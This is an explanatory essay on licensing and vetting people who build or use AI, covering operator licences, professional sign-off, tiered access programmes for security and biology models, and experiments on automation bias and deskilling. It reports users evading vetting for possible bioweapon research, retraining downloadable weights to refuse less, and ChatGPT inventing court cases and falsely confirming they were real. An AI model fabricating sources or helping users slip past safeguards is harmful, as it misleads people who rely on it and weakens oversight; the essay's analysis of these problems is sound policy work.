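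A short course can be valuable if it teaches something as useful as handwashing was for midwives. But the proposal leaves the syllabus for later, so it is hard to say whether this course would teach anything that useful.

The choice of issuers is more worrying. The proposal predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences will be the most successful, and presents this as an advantage. But this competition could favour issuers that pass everyone. Government audits could keep the pass mark up, but candidates taking an online exam at home could still get a chatbot to answer the questions.

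The proposal's definition of an advanced system is also a poor fit, because it borrows the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which depends largely on what a system is for. A recruiter using a simple tool to rank applicants would need a licence, while someone asking a general chatbot for malicious code might not. A single class of licence is also too broad, as a general crane certificate is, since a user who has learned to check legal citations is no better prepared to supervise a tool that analyses brain scans.

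The licence is mainly meant to reduce malicious use and accidents within organisations, but its biggest problem is that a course does very little to prevent malicious use. A fraudster can learn the rules of safe use as easily as anybody else. The proposal cites evidence linking background checks on American gun buyers to a 15% drop in homicides, then rejects such checks for AI users because they would be slow, costly and unpopular. Without them, the licence is cheaper but lacks the measure most likely to stop malicious users.

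One reader replied that committees and pressure groups might fill the exam with arbitrary rules instead of testing expertise, and that an international body would give China and Russia a vote on what software people elsewhere may use. The reader also expected companies to use the licence against their competitors, as incumbents in other licensed occupations have done. The reader further argued that the idea should be rejected simply because every licence ultimately rests on the threat of force. That argument is weaker than the practical objections and unlikely to persuade many people, since it applies equally to driving licences.

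### A professional who signs for the system

NiFhaolain and colleagues propose a new professional called an "AI Architect", though they are not attached to the title. The law would require an architect to sign off on certain AI systems during development and again at deployment. The architect would also oversee any substantial change to the system or its setting. Most programmers would not need to be architects.

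The architect would also be the person entitled to explain a system's decisions. If a bank's model refuses a loan, software can often show which parts of the application counted most, but not why they should count, so someone has to turn the output into a reason the customer can understand and challenge. NiFhaolain and colleagues worry about "altered" explanations, such as those of a bank employee who hides an improper motive for refusing loans, but an architect who did this would risk her career.

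Her regulatory body could discipline her, and in the worst cases a court could strike her off the register. People she had harmed could sue her for negligence, and her insurance would pay the damages. NiFhaolain and colleagues counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland. In 69 of them, practitioners must carry this kind of insurance. The work in all 69 affects people's health, safety or rights, as many AI systems do.

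The best part of the proposal protects the architect from pressure by her employer, which an exam for individuals does not do. Her professional duties would take precedence over the employer's instructions, as they do for a company's in-house solicitor, and the employer could not lawfully dismiss her for refusing to sign. A company could still look for the most compliant architect it could find, or never promote a strict one, but the architect would have much more protection than an in-house ethics adviser, whose job the company can abolish.

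A signature is still only as reliable as the check behind it, as Eric Cropp's approval of the saline bag showed. Tools for explaining AI models can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, so an honest architect might sign a false explanation. The colleagues judging her conduct would probably clear her if nobody in the profession could have spotted the error, and the customer would still not know why the bank had refused the loan.

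### Licensing the engineers who build AI

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants the licence to apply earlier, while engineers are still designing the system. A licensing body made up of AI engineers would decide whether candidates must pass an exam or have work experience, and what counts as building AI. It would also write a code of conduct and detailed guidelines for practice. An engineer who failed to check training data for serious problems, for example, could face a fine or lose her licence.

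Injured people could also sue engineers for malpractice. Courts would compare an engineer's work with accepted practice in her profession, which protects a careful engineer whose model fails unpredictably. But if the profession as a whole tests its models badly, an engineer who does the same will usually avoid liability. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and thinks engineers could use their professional duties to resist a rushed launch.

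Critics object that AI does not yet have standards to test anyone against. Sharma replies that medicine and law are also partly arts, and that their standards began as crude rules against the worst practices. She points out that engineers already have ways to test for bias and to "red-team" a system (deliberately try to make it fail). Some people also build models without knowing the basic statistics they need.

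This is a good answer for a minimum standard. An examiner does not need to know how to build a perfectly safe model to fail someone who can't tell whether a test result is due to chance. The answer is less convincing for the most capable models, where nobody may yet know how to detect the most dangerous mistakes. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted that it was feasible. One of his readers argued that licensing suits slow-moving fields, and that in a fast-moving one it would test people on skills the industry no longer uses.

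Earlier attempts to license software engineers are not encouraging. Texas became the first American state to license them in 1998, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national exam began in 2013 and ended in April 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Hadley attributes the failure to a lack of interest outside Texas, broad exemptions within it and weak enforcement.

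Only 81 candidates sat the exam because hardly anybody needed the licence, so the low number is little evidence of whether the exam was any good. Most American states also exempt engineers in other fields from licensing if they work on their own employer's products. Many AI developers are in that position, so a licence with the same exemption would miss most of the people Sharma has in mind. In Canada, according to NiFhaolain and colleagues, every province and territory restricts the title of software engineer, but they do not control the work itself uniformly.

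A narrower licence might work better. Hadley mentions that the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt suggested concentrating on developers of riskier tools or tools for the public sector, such as face recognition for the police. That would involve far fewer people. The police could also enforce the licence by refusing to buy a tool unless a licensed engineer had approved it.

### Qualifying users and their organisations

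The essay in TIME starts by noting that the American military trusts very young people with very dangerous equipment. They may first have to complete courses and an apprenticeship and pass an oral exam, depending on how complicated and lethal the equipment is and how much they will decide alone. Checklists help qualified people who are tired or bored.

The military also qualifies whole units. An aircraft carrier and its pilots must show together that they can operate safely, even if every pilot is already qualified. Authority is separate from qualification, so an officer qualified to release weapons must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain types.

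A radiologist might qualify to use a hospital's head-scan tool, and her department might then have to show that it could catch the tool's errors with its normal staffing. Testing the department could reveal that four good radiologists were doing the work of six, which testing them individually would not. The hospital would also decide who had the authority to switch the tool off.

For especially dangerous work, such as designing biological agents, the essay suggests giving each user a unique identifier, like the number on a driving licence, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse. It recommends starting with a few important sectors, collecting reports of harm, then running pilots in different places and comparing the results. This would let researchers measure the effect of licensing, as the staggered midwifery laws did.

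The essay concedes that qualifications would create bureaucracy, keep some people away from useful tools, and make misuse harder without necessarily preventing it. An AI exam for the public would also be harder to enforce than a navy's exam. A navy employs its sailors and guards its missiles, so it can stop a sailor who fails from firing one, but a member of the public who fails can open another company's chatbot.

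### What the existing credentials test

Employers who want proof of competence in AI can already ask for several voluntary credentials. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies "AI governance professionals" with a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, which laws apply and how organisations should manage its development and use. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a multiple-choice exam in AI auditing to people who already hold a recognised audit credential. Universities award certificates in AI, usually for completing technical courses.

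These exams test useful knowledge, but they are closer to a driver's theory test than to a road test. Credentials in AI ethics may also fail to change behavior, even if they teach the right principles. Hadley cites an experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics made no difference to how students and professionals responded to 11 ethical decisions about software. She also found that two commercial ethics certificates were short and seemed to have attracted few people.

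Computer security has a better model. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) credential get almost 24 hours to break into machines on a test network and another day to write a report. The setting is still artificial, but the exam is difficult to pass without being able to do the work.

### Vetted access for security work

AI companies have introduced a private system that resembles licensing, called vetted access. A company releases a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The main examples are in computer security, where defenders often need to know exactly how an attack would work.

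According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards and is available to anyone. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for work in security and the life sciences, and is available only to vetted users. Vetting users therefore replaces some of the safeguards built into the system.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. The lower tier, Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The higher tier, Red, adds authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an account, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red. Users in both tiers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

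OpenAI's two access tiers give users very different amounts of help. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of sensitive requests, which included bypassing a login and combining several software flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
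| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

A Blue user therefore gets very little extra help with attacks. Much depends on the checks for Red, because the figures show that anyone who passes them dishonestly gains almost everything the safeguards were holding back.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and allows each up to 75 users. These organisations must attest that they run background checks, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

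Google checks the organisation more than the individual. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company looks into an applicant's security history and ethical record. Approved organisations may give access only to their own security teams and must track which employees use that access and how.

Companies can withdraw access much faster than a licensing board could. Anthropic can do so at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Individual Daybreak users can lose access if they turn off the required security settings, and they must then apply again. After OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

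Revoking access quickly matters if a user is in the middle of an attack. But a security tester who depends on one of these models for her living has far less protection than a nurse facing a licensing board, who can expect to hear the evidence and challenge the decision. Vetted access is also easier for dishonest people to get around than a licence, because a user banned by one AI company can apply to another, whereas a struck-off doctor can't practise at another hospital. An identifier like the one in the TIME essay would help if the companies agreed to share it.

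### Vetted access for biology

Biology is harder because a request that could help someone make a weapon may look like ordinary medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. When a user asks about subjects such as virology or toxicology, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development, and plans to give scientists fuller access through a vetting programme it has set up with the US government.

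OpenAI has separate arrangements for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must have a way to report misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend its access without a refund.

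GPT-Rosalind has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. OpenAI judges applicants on the public benefit of their research, their oversight and their security, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The company's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription is not enough to gain access. Laboratories at American universities can get access through a separate route.

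These arrangements most resemble the company licence in industrial radiography, because the institution is responsible for the people it gives access to. Unlike radiography regulators, OpenAI largely lets the institution choose the users.

Initial checks can't catch everyone. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work until Anthropic noticed a pattern and blocked them.

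### Why the checks say little about skill

Almost all of these checks concern who the applicants are, what they want to do and whether they can keep their accounts secure. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security capabilities, but it does not list an exam among the requirements for Daybreak. The main exception is Anthropic's middle tier, where an in-house team can support its application with published research, a report from an earlier test or certificates such as the OSCP. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, along with other evidence that it is a genuine business.

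This makes sense because the companies are afraid of criminals. A skills test protects the public from well-meaning people who make mistakes, but not from criminals, who are more dangerous the more skilled they are. Anthropic seems to use certificates mainly as evidence that someone is a security tester, whereas an operator licence is meant to show competence. A vetted user could still crash a hospital's network during an authorised test because she did not understand what the model was doing.

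Checking applicants' purposes can reject many honest people and still admit some attackers. Suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 100 intend harm. If the checks stop 90% of those 100 and wrongly reject 5% of everyone else, 10 attackers get in and about 5,000 honest applicants are rejected. A company could reject fewer honest people by relaxing the checks, but more attackers would get in.

Honest applicants may need the model urgently. A security architect quoted by Poireault welcomed Daybreak Blue because staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been unable to use the most advanced models while responding to an attack. He also argued that organisations should limit what an AI agent can reach on their own networks rather than depend on the model's safeguards. This is good advice, because those limits work against an approved user's mistakes as well as an attacker.

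### More than a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI. If each of them had to study for 5 to 12 hours to get a licence, they would spend 5 to 12 billion hours in total, about a year's work for 2.5 to 6 million people. Most would gain very little, since they use AI for things like rewriting emails. Companies would also have to link every account to a licence, and so to a real person, which would make it much easier to keep a record of what each person had asked.

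A licence only for dangerous uses would be far cheaper than one for all uses, but people often mix safe and dangerous uses in one conversation. Someone may ask for a recipe and a minute later ask how much of a medicine to give a child. The second question is much riskier, but a parent who needs the answer right away won't take an exam first. It would be better to regulate the system so that it answers such questions safely.

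These numbers are less of a problem for the other proposals. One architect could sign off a tool that 10,000 clinicians use, so her training would cost very little per user. A general chatbot would be harder for her to sign off, because she could not examine every task its users might think of. There are also far fewer engineers than users, and the TIME essay proposes starting with a few sectors.

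Vetted access affects only people who want the restricted capabilities, but it can still cause delays. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its middle tier within two weeks, but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Applications from organisations with at most 75 users each are already causing delays, so similar checks on a billion people seem unworkable.

### Models that anyone can download

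Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model privately. No company sees the requests or can cut off the user's access, and a user with some technical skill can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. One of Schneier's readers asked how anyone could enforce a licence on engineers when people can download a model from anywhere in the world and run it.

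The AI Driver's Licence is weakest here because it depends on companies checking their customers. A website could require a licence for each download, but one licensed person could then share the file with everyone else. The reader who objected to the proposal compared it with America's old rules against exporting cryptography. In 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP got round those rules by publishing its code as a printed book, and the government had relaxed most of the restrictions by 2000. Model weights are too large to print, but once online they are as easy to copy as PGP's code.

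Licences work better when they apply to an activity the authorities can see. A radiologist needs a medical licence whether her hospital rents its model or downloads it. A bank could not avoid hiring an architect by running a foreign model on its own computers, because its customers would still know it had refused their loans. Sharma's licence could cover an American engineer who adapts a downloaded model for that bank, but not the people abroad who first trained it. These licences would not stop someone who writes malicious software at home and has no customers, employer or licence to lose.

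Vetted access has a similar limit, since restricting one model does little if an equally capable one is freely available. This became a public argument in June 2026, when the American government intervened in two releases. According to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI then restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at President Trump's request.

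Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Fable, and any risks he found were also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the government kept a useful tool from defenders without denying attackers much. His argument is weaker for Mythos, because Anthropic had presented Fable as the safer version of that model.

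Delaying attackers' access to a capable model can be valuable even when a downloadable model will eventually catch up. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, and Poireault reports that Google has fixed it. If defenders with early access could fix 10% of the remaining flaws in their software each month, a six-month delay would let them fix 47% before attackers got an equally good model, and a one-year delay would let them fix 72%.

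A six-month head start helps much less in biology. Defenders can't make everyone immune to a new virus by sending out an update, and OpenAI estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years from the choice of a biological target to approval in the United States. Restricting access to the most capable biology models is still worthwhile while no downloadable model matches them, but it will not give researchers enough time to develop many treatments.

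## Whether training and credentials help people catch AI errors

An operator licence for AI is worth requiring only if people who hold one catch more errors than people who don't. Hardly anyone holds such a licence yet, so researchers can't compare the two groups directly. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give doctors, nurses or students wrong AI advice and count how many follow it.

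An AI tool can help on average even if people often follow its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. A hospital shouldn't give up these benefits just because radiologists sometimes trust the software too much, but it still needs to know who will notice when the software is wrong.

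### Experience and wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

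When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group contained only five people. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

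The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in normal use, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how they would have done without one. If the 12 mammograms were unusually difficult, the radiologists would have misread some anyway.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 pictures of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, first without advice and then with invented AI advice that was wrong for three of the pictures. On those three, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience.

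The experienced doctors were twice as accurate as the students under wrong advice, but the advice lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most of the doctors' advantage came from already knowing more about eardrums. Hedman and colleagues also measured automation bias by comparing errors with and without the AI, and the most experienced doctors did somewhat better on this measure than the least experienced. Three pictures are too few to settle which of these results more fairly describes the effect of experience.

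Participants who had answered correctly sometimes switched to a wrong answer for no good reason, doing so 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with them. They switched 54% of the time when the AI contradicted them, so its advice seems to have caused most of those switches.

Two smaller experiments give more reason to think experience helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Wrong estimates badly misled trainees in their first three years but had almost no effect on those in their last two. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians judged whether children had autism, and those still in training were wrong every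 time the AI was.

| Experiment | Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Answers given under wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 132 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 60 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% | 75 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% | 75 |
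| Leroy and colleagues | Still in training | 69% | 0% | 4 |
| Leroy and colleagues | Fully trained | 56% | 67% | 6 |

As the last column shows, the autism result deserves little weight because the percentages imply that clinicians in training made only four decisions when given wrong advice.

The breast scan result is stronger, but the task was easier in that the trainees read a description of what the scan showed, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had to find it in the image. The wrong risk estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a trainee who understood the description had a good chance of noticing. The advanced trainees evidently did, since they typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early trainees. The advanced trainees had all completed a placement in breast imaging,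 but they had also spent more years in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the placement from that of the extra years.

### A certificate in the work itself

The closest thing to a comparison between people with and without a credential is a study from German hospitals and clinics, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues. In it, 210 nurses and physicians looked for a complication of chronic wounds in photographs. They judged six photographs alone and six with advice from an AI, half of which was wrong. People with certified training in wound care accepted 29% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for people without it.

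Some of this gap may reflect who chooses to take the training. A nurse who signs up for a wound care course probably sees more wounds and is more interested in them. After Kücking and colleagues adjusted for diagnostic skill, profession, age and other differences, the gap shrank from about 17 points to 12.5, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 20. The remaining gap makes it more likely that the training itself helped, though only a trial that randomly assigned people to it could confirm that.

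By the same calculation, being a physician rather than a nurse reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about 9 points. A narrow certificate in the task therefore seems to have helped at least as much as a doctor's much longer, more general training. This supports the crane employers' view that a general certificate is no substitute for skill in the particular job. However, the certificate was in wound care, not AI.

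If a hospital let only the certified staff in this experiment use the AI, the share of wrong advice that users accepted would fall from 39% to 29%, but the hospital would have to exclude 120 of the 210 people. Those 120 could gain the most from good advice. Training them would be better than excluding them, if the training works as well on people who did not choose it as on those who did.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same task with 223 clinicians, compared the effect of people's qualifications with the effect of the AI being right. The participants probably overlap with the first group, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper estimates that if a clinician would be right half the time when the AI is wrong, a relevant qualification would raise that to about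 58%, while correct advice from the AI would raise it to about 91%. A hospital with money for either a better tool or better-qualified users would often do more good by buying the tool.

### Training people about AI

A medical qualification teaches people to recognise a wound or a tumour, but many proposed AI credentials would teach them about AI. The main trial with people who had taken a course about AI is Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians, from several institutions in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

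Qazi and colleagues gave physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned some physicians to get unaltered recommendations and others to get recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

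The physicians therefore still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation. But the trial included no untrained physicians, so it does not show whether the training reduced the 14-point loss.

The same gap affects a more positive result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. An American trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, found almost no benefit from GPT-4, with physicians scoring 76% with it and 74% without it. The two trials don't show that training explains the difference in benefit. Physicians without a model scored much lower in the first trial than in the second, so the cases, the marking or the physicians must have been very different.

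Measuring the effect of training requires giving it to some people and not to others, and few experiments have done this. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers randomly gave 175 first-year students different information about an AI's accuracy before they classified pictures of cells for a fictional disease. Warning students that the AI could make errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. The result is useful because a warning costs almost nothing, but it may not hold for experienced radiologists diagnosing real diseases.

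Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared only warning people that an automated aid might fail with also letting them experience its failures in training. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life support system with an aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students, and for half of them the aid also missed two out of ten faults during training.

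In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. In an earlier experiment from the same research programme, by contrast, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

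Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The pattern still makes sense, because checking whether an alarm should have sounded is different from checking whether a diagnosis is right. The students who had only heard the warning did much better when the aid missed a second fault, with only 22% failing to notice. Experiencing a real failure had helped them in a way the warning had not. It is better for people to have that experience in a simulator than with a patient.

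A course for people who use the head-scan tool should therefore include both false alarms and bleeds that the tool misses. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI missed, their typical detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. Training readers only to question the prompts would not have helped them find these cancers, because the AI had not flagged them.

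Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of older studies that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The later experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated. But Manzey's own experiments suggest that the right practice can greatly reduce particular errors, and a licence can be worthwhile without eliminating errors.

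The content of a course matters because training can improve some kinds of knowledge about AI without clearly improving others. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had AI literacy training scored higher than a control group on a questionnaire about AI, especially on understanding data and concepts, but not measurably higher on recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. Neither the questionnaire nor most existing AI credentials test whether people can catch a wrong diagnosis.

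Training about AI may also be too narrow. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If people tend to defer to any confident adviser, teaching them how language models work will only partly correct that habit.

### Responsibility and cues on the screen

A licence might also make people more careful because they could lose it. Dratsch suggested that users who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias. The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, people who had learned about the software's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but people who were reminded of their responsibility did not. The threat of losing a licence is much stronger than a reminder, so it may work better. It may also make people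 do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which could mean agreeing with the AI.

A change to the software helped even people who already had training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in earlier tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

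This result is promising because the traffic light directed attention to the cases that needed it. A hospital could also introduce it overnight, while training all its staff would take months. But planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all the models make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, the light could be green for a wrong answer, and physicians might check that answer less than they would have with no light.

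### Wrong answers with convincing sources

Developers often add sources to an AI's answers so that users can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer.

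With the AI's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, mostly among the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. In those 48 cases, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 (92%) when they thought that none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did.

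The figures come from a small number of cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so a high rating may be partly a result of their trust in the answer rather than its cause. The safest conclusion is that physicians accept wrong answers most often when the evidence looks good to them.

Sources are still useful. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a passage supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. But teaching people to "check the sources" would not be enough, because these physicians did check them. They needed to distinguish a passage about the right disease from one that established the answer, which depends more on knowledge of dermatology than of AI.

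### Losing skill through using AI

Even if training works at first, the skill may fade once an AI does most of the work. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

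The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more people out of every 100.

Doctors may have started using the software for certain kinds of patients, leaving a different mix of patients for examinations without it. The season or other changes at the centres could also have affected the results. Three months is too short to tell whether the loss lasts. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but Sánchez is right to treat it as an early signal. His search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

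The decline would not necessarily make patients worse off while the software was running. In a separate trial, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors would need their own skill when the software was unavailable or missed something, which is when an overseer is supposed to help.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people get less practice at the work they are meant to check. It recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. It also suggests that many overseers could no longer do the job unaided, but gives no measurements of this. The recommendation is sensible even if the problem is smaller than the paper suggests, as long as patients' care does not suffer too much during the sessions without AI. A hospital could limit that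 risk by using old scans for practice.

A licence's renewal requirements may matter more than its entry requirements, because someone who passed a difficult exam before getting an AI tool could be considerably worse at catching errors five years later. The rules for industrial radiographers, whose safety officers must watch them work every six months, are a better model than those for crane operators, who retest every five years.

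### Invented cases in court

Lawyers provide a test outside the laboratory, since they have passed an exam, can lose their licence and know that a case they cite must exist. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer who did the research had practised for about 30 years. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were.

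Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases that involve invented citations and other AI fabrications. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he had identified at least 490 filings, and the database has grown considerably since. Most came from people representing themselves rather than from lawyers.

We cannot infer from that share how much a law licence helps, because lawyers write far more filings than other people do. Suppose lawyers were responsible for 40% of the filings with invented cases but 80% of all filings. A filing by someone without a lawyer would then be six times as likely to contain an invented case as a filing by a lawyer. We still could not attribute that whole difference to the licence, because lawyers also have assistants, paid databases and colleagues who read their drafts. The database also includes only fabrications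 that somebody noticed and a court dealt with.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, looked at 114 of the American cases that involved lawyers. About nine in ten of the law firms were small or had only one lawyer. This is partly to be expected, because many American lawyers work in such firms. But the figure also fits the idea that support at work matters, since a lawyer in a large firm has the same kind of licence as a lawyer working alone.

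Invented citations should be among the easiest AI errors to catch. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, whereas a radiologist can't look up whether a faint shadow is a bleed. The lawyers who filed invented cases had the skill to check them but didn't use it, so another exam would do little to prevent such filings. Discipline might do more, and software that checked every citation against a legal database before filing would probably do the most.

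British medicine may soon provide similar evidence. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. These cases will show what kinds of mistakes licensed doctors make, but not how often.

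### An exam with planted errors

An exam for overseers could measure their catch rate directly. For the head-scan tool, it might work like this:

1. The examiner collects scans for which later tests or follow-up have established the right diagnosis.
2. The examiner keeps the tool's real output for most of them and adds errors of the kinds that the tool is known to make.
3. The candidate works through the scans at the speed of a normal shift.
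4. The examiner counts how many errors the candidate catches, and how often the candidate overrules the tool when it is right.

The last step of the exam needs to count both the wrong advice a candidate rejects and the right advice they accept, because a candidate who rejected everything would catch every error and make the tool useless. Chanda and colleagues measured both, and found that physicians resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice when their initial judgment had been right and adopted 64.3% of the right advice when it had been wrong.

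Such an exam would need a lot of errors to be fair. Suppose it contains 20 and the pass mark is 16.

| True catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

This exam would reliably fail weak overseers, but it would also fail more than a third of those who can catch 80% of errors, the pass mark. Planting more errors would make the exam more precise.

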